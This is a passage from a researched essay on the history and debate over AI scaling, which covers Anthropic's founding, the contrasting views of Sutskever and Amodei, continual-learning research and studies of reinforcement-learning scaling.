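The scaling-laws paper had ten authors, four of whom (Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Amodei) left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic.

In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei gave two reasons for founding Anthropic. The group had come to believe that models would keep improving across all kinds of mental work, with serious consequences for the economy and national security. They also believed that such a technology needed unusual care, and that OpenAI's leaders were not taking this seriously. He said those leaders generally agreed about scaling, so belief in scaling can't explain the split, though it may explain why the group was in a hurry to leave. One person who left told Hao that the cost of competing would keep rising, so the group felt it had to leave soon or not at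 all.

The two beliefs also fit together logically. Amodei told Patel that good values are "not guaranteed to emerge with scale". If that is true and ability does grow with size, a larger model can be more capable without being safer, so somebody has to work on safety separately. Hao reports that safety was part of Amodei's interest in GPT-2. His safety team had been using human feedback to train simple simulated robots, and he told her in 2019 that they wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with.

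Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) also argues that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to them and the company had to build such models itself. Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish work on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It also wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it. Amodei told the Council that the delay was about six months and had "real commercial consequences".

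Critics in the AI safety community answer that the founders had already sped up the race they were worried about. They had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and had published a formula that every competitor could use to estimate what more spending would achieve. The evidence for this is strong. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that, as a result of Kaplan's law, the field had been training ever larger models. Hao reports that because of GPT-3, DeepMind put more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Meta asked for their companies to do the same. Critics add that Anthropic later competed on ability too, for example by releasing a model that could handle much longer documents than ChatGPT.

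One reply from the founders and their allies is that someone else would have scaled up language models anyway. Sam Altman used similar reasoning before OpenAI existed. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he said that if AI was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The argument is probably right about the direction of research but weaker on timing, because Hao found that other companies did not put vast sums into the approach until ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

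Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI who later became an Anthropic trustee, has defended early scaling on different grounds. He argues that if developers had waited, chips would have kept improving, and AI might then have advanced much more abruptly, leaving people less time to adapt. Critics point out that buying more chips also leads manufacturers to make more of them.

Amodei's preferred defence is what he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic sets an example that competitors feel pressure to follow. Anthropic was the first to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, and he says other companies followed within months. That effect is real, but it came in 2023 and doesn't cancel the earlier acceleration. Anthropic's restraint with Claude better answers the charge that it started the race, since it was OpenAI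 that released ChatGPT.

### How much the remark explains

Documents from the time show a much less direct path from Sutskever's remark to the scaling laws and then to Anthropic than Amodei's story suggests.

In February 2016, within months of when Amodei probably heard the remark, Sutskever sent Musk an email that OpenAI (2024) later published during its legal dispute with him. Sutskever wrote that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas", and that massive clusters of computers, though worth getting, "play a less important role". He listed learning without labels and carrying over knowledge from one task to another among the unsolved problems. He evidently did not think, at that point, that models mainly needed to be bigger.

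By the summer of 2017 Sutskever's emphasis had changed, and he told Musk and others that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. In July he wrote that neural networks had been "right all along" and had needed modern hardware, and he asked for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000. He still thought several key ideas were missing, but expected researchers to find them once they had enough computing power.

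The emails suggest a more immediate cause than the remark. OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2, and the system needed far more compute than the team had expected. In a separate account that Sutskever co-wrote, OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. OpenAI had an interest in telling it this way, because it was defending its decision to seek profits, but the emails were written at the time and fit the account.

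They also show that Sutskever had not settled on language. He expected the missing algorithm to come from agents competing in a simulated world, and he predicted, wrongly, that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. The move to language owed more to Alec Radford, the first author of the GPT-1 paper. Amodei says Radford's work "really solidified and convinced" him.

Amodei had publicly stated his own belief in scaling by 2018. He and Danny Hernandez wrote OpenAI's analysis "AI and Compute", which OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reproduces. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012, and wrote that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance". They also listed new algorithms and data as drivers. The transformer was one of the most important ideas behind GPT-3, yet they estimated that the original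 model took only about a third of the compute of Amodei's speech system at Baidu.

The remark probably made Amodei readier to look beyond speech for the same pattern in games, robotics and text. Even so, he told Patel in 2026 that in 2019 he still gave roughly even odds that scaling would lead to the kind of AI he now expects. Sutskever influenced OpenAI more through his work there, co-authoring the GPT-1 and GPT-2 papers and supporting the bet on GPT-3.

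The scaling laws did not depend on the remark. Kaplan and colleagues cited the power laws that Baidu researchers had published in 2017 as perhaps the closest work to their own. OpenAI added a much wider range of measurements on language, and its leaders were willing to commit 10,000 chips to training the next, larger model.

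## 2023 to 2026: the case against the remark, and how its two sources diverged

The scaling laws would have failed if a larger model had missed the loss they predicted. Sutskever's remark includes no number to check, and neither do many of the broader claims people make for scale. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) approach this problem by splitting the scaling hypothesis into a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that error on new data falls as a power law of compute, and the strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as that error falls.

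The weak version is easy to test, because it would be false if someone spent far more compute and the loss stayed flat. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin still call it uninteresting, because nobody would care about the loss if it had no connection with what models can do. The strong version is about abilities, which people do care about, but in their view no result could refute it, because it doesn't say which abilities will emerge or when. If a larger model lacks some ability, a believer can say that a later model will have it.

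In 2023, Sutskever made an argument that is supposed to connect the two versions. He told Patel that to predict the next word really well, a model has to understand whatever in the world led someone to write it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this the compression hypothesis and find the evidence incomplete. Some language models build an internal picture of the board in the game Othello and use it to choose moves, but little work has examined how the complexity of what a model learns changes during training. They also doubt the tests of models' ability. For example, commentators had given GPT-4 an IQ of 150 without showing that IQ tests measure the same thing in a model as in a person.

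Their verdict on the weak version seems harsh, since companies use scaling laws to choose designs on small models before paying for large ones. The strong version is untestable mainly because it defines emergence as unpredictable, but a believer can drop that part. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-4 by forecasting the model's pass rate on a set of coding problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecast could have been wrong, but it covered only one skill, and OpenAI acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict.

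A testable version of Sutskever's remark would have to specify in advance the task, the data, the range of model sizes, the expected score and the fixes that researchers may use. For example, someone might predict that each tenfold increase in compute will add at least five points on a named set of unfamiliar tasks, up to a stated budget and with no change of method. If the method could change, a new invention could make the prediction come true, and the result would be little evidence about scale. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend registering predictions before an experiment and using several measures of success.

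### Networks that stop learning

Engineers usually train a network and then stop changing its parameters. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues instead kept training networks through thousands of tasks in a row, in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). In their main image experiment, each task gave the network 1,200 small pictures from two ImageNet classes to tell apart, and the next task used another pair. The pairs came in random order, so later tasks were no harder on average.

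In a 2023 preprint of the work, the team reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, even though the network had seen many more pictures by then. Its error rate had roughly doubled, and it was doing about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixel values. The decline occurred with many network designs and training algorithms, and batch normalisation did not prevent it.

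The team found that several changes inside the networks accompanied the decline. More and more units output zero whatever the input, so gradients no longer reached them. The weights grew, which tends to make training less stable, and the remaining units increasingly duplicated one another. A new network avoids these problems because its random starting weights are small and varied, but ordinary backpropagation benefits from this randomness only at the start of training.

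Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps renewing it. The algorithm tracks how much each unit contributes to the rest of the network, and at each step it resets a tiny fraction of the least useful ones. A reset unit gets random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already does. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn for as long as the team tested them. Penalising large weights also helped considerably.

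Rich Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", co-wrote the paper. In October 2026 he discussed the subject with Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder at a new company, Oak Lab, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton argued that "continual learning" should be a redundant phrase, since all learning is continual. He and Javed reason that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it always needs updating. According to Sequoia Capital's summary, Sutton also thinks that language models cover only about a quarter of what intelligence involves. He considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" by the approach that led to continual backpropagation. Forgetting is the loss of old skills, which is different from loss of plasticity, the loss of the ability to gain new ones. The image experiment doesn't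 support his claim about forgetting, because it tested only each new task.

Loss of plasticity means that Sutskever's remark holds at best for a fresh network, or for one that somebody keeps repairing. The network had good data and sound numerics at the start and learned well, but further training made it worse at learning. A defender of the remark would be partly right to call this one more removable obstacle, since continual backpropagation, much like batch normalisation, is a small, general change that contains no knowledge of images. The problem matters less for today's language models, which learn from one broad mixture of text and then stay fixed, than for a system meant to keep learning while in use.

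### Sutskever's doubts about the recipe

Sutskever stated his own doubts in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, while accepting an award for his 2014 translation paper. He said that pre-training as the field knew it would end because there is only one internet, even though chips and algorithms keep improving. He compared the internet's text to a fossil fuel. His warning was about the supply of good data, so it was compatible with everything Amodei had taken from the remark.

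Eleven months later he went further, telling Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take some years. He said companies loved the pre-training recipe because more data and compute reliably gave a better model, which made it a low-risk way to spend money. But with scale now so large, he didn't believe another hundredfold increase would transform everything. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out".

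His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people. He described a model that does very well on hard tests but fixes a bug by introducing a second one, and then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He compared it to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said that another student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. Sutskever suspected that companies make the problem worse by choosing RL tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on.

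He also thought RL used compute inefficiently. In the usual form of RL, a model may take thousands of steps before it produces an answer, and it learns nothing until that answer is graded. A value function, which estimates partway through how well the model is doing, would let it learn sooner. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong. When Patel said that such estimates might be hard to learn for long chains of reasoning, Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning" and that there was "nothing deep learning can't do".

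So he still believed that networks could learn almost anything, but doubted that current methods were a good way to train them. This was only a partial reversal, since he had also written in his 2016 email to Musk that the field lacked key ideas and that large clusters mattered less. He pointed out to Patel that AlexNet needed only two GPUs and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

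His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is a bet on that view. In July 2026, however, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would invest in SSI and supply it with its newest chips, which would increase the company's compute tenfold. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". That is consistent with what he had told Patel, since he never argued that scale would be useless once someone had a better method. NVIDIA saw some of the research before investing, which is some evidence that it has promise, but NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in selling chips.

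Outsiders have little else by which to judge Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He has said that its work concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. In late August an investor, Gavin Baker, said SSI would launch its first language model within days, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Others speculated that the model would update its own parameters as it read. By 14 November, 29 months after it was founded, SSI had still released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026).

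### Amodei's answer

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he still held the hypothesis from his memo and had seen little that conflicted with it. Pre-training was still producing gains, and RL now showed the same pattern. He said other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests rose in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw this on a wide variety of tasks. If ten times as much training raises a score from 40% to 50%, reaching 60% takes another tenfold increase.

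Patel raised an objection with Amodei, based on Sutton's views. A system with the core of human learning wouldn't need specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet or a web browser, so perhaps companies were scaling the wrong thing. Amodei answered that these environments were meant to produce generalisation, as broad internet text had done for GPT-2, and not to teach every skill separately. RL had begun with narrow tasks such as mathematics contests, and he expected it to generalise better as the tasks became more varied.

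Amodei agreed that the amount of data models need was a real puzzle, though he guessed that it didn't matter. A common estimate is that a child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is at least 10,000 times as much. He argued that a model starts from random numbers, while a human brain starts with structure that evolution provided, so pre-training has to supply some of that structure as well as some of what a child learns. Once trained, a model can learn quickly from material in its context, the text it can take into account at one time, which may run to a million tokens.

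Sutskever had already answered part of this. He accepted that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, which suggested to him that people simply have a better way of learning. The human genome also holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to store the equivalent of a trillion words. So even if mathematics draws on much older abilities, such as spatial reasoning, whatever evolution passed on must be compact, and a good learning method is a plausible candidate. Sutskever did allow for another "blocker", which was that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case matching people would also take more compute.

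Learning from context is a better answer, because models already do it. But the parameters don't change, so what a model learns in one conversation is normally gone in the next unless someone supplies it again. Amodei may be right that a long enough context makes this limitation unimportant for many jobs, but Sutskever thinks it is central. The superintelligence he described to Patel was something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it.

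### What the RL studies show

A large public study of RL scaling appeared in October 2025, a month before Sutskever's interview, and it supports each man in part. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of training language models with RL, mostly on mathematics. They fitted the scores with an S-shaped curve:

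score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, C is the compute spent, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Such a curve can look log-linear for a long time. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, and B is 1. Going from a tenth of M to M raises the score from 24% to 40%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 56%. A third tenfold increase adds only three points. A company that had seen only the first two increases would have good evidence for Amodei's pattern and no sign of the ceiling. Any percentage score has to level off by 100%, but this one would level off with 40% of the problems unsolved.

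The curves were predictable, which supports Amodei. The team could forecast the rest of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its earlier part. Many details of method changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but others changed the ceiling itself. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, because the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them had been giving slightly different probabilities. As in 2010, numerical problems had looked like a limit on what the model could learn. A larger model also had a higher ceiling.

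But the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so these curves are weak evidence on the generalisation that Sutskever was worried about. Yue, Chen and colleagues examined a related doubt in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with RL solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models solved more when given many attempts. In those cases RL had mostly made the model better at finding answers it could already reach, which is close to what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling. *ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, then reported that longer RL on more varied tasks produced solutions that the original model never found. That result supports Amodei, who had listed both the length of training and the breadth of data in his memo.

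Progress has not stalled since Sutskever's interview. Amodei said in February that models were writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some of its customers, though he called this a weak measure because it counts lines rather than finished work. Models have since become considerably more capable, including at long tasks they carry out on their own. This weakens any claim that the recipe was nearly exhausted in 2025. It is consistent with Sutskever's view, since he expected current methods to keep improving for a while and to bring in enormous revenue even if they eventually stalled.

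It is also hard to say how much of this progress came from scale. RL on long chains of reasoning was a new method when OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, and NVIDIA's announcement credits Sutskever with leading the research behind it. Companies then improved the results by using far more compute. Amodei sees this as an instance of the old hypothesis, because his memo already allowed for any objective that can keep scaling. That makes the memo hard to refute, since almost any successful new training method can be made to fit it after the fact. But the memo did name RL in advance, though someone still had to find a form of RL that worked on language models.

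The clearest way to separate the two views would be to measure how much models improve on kinds of task they weren't trained on as RL compute and the variety of training tasks increase. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already saw substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no figures. He put the chance of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and said his small remaining doubt was mainly about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery. Sutskever forecast that a system that learns as well as a person would take 5 to 20 years.
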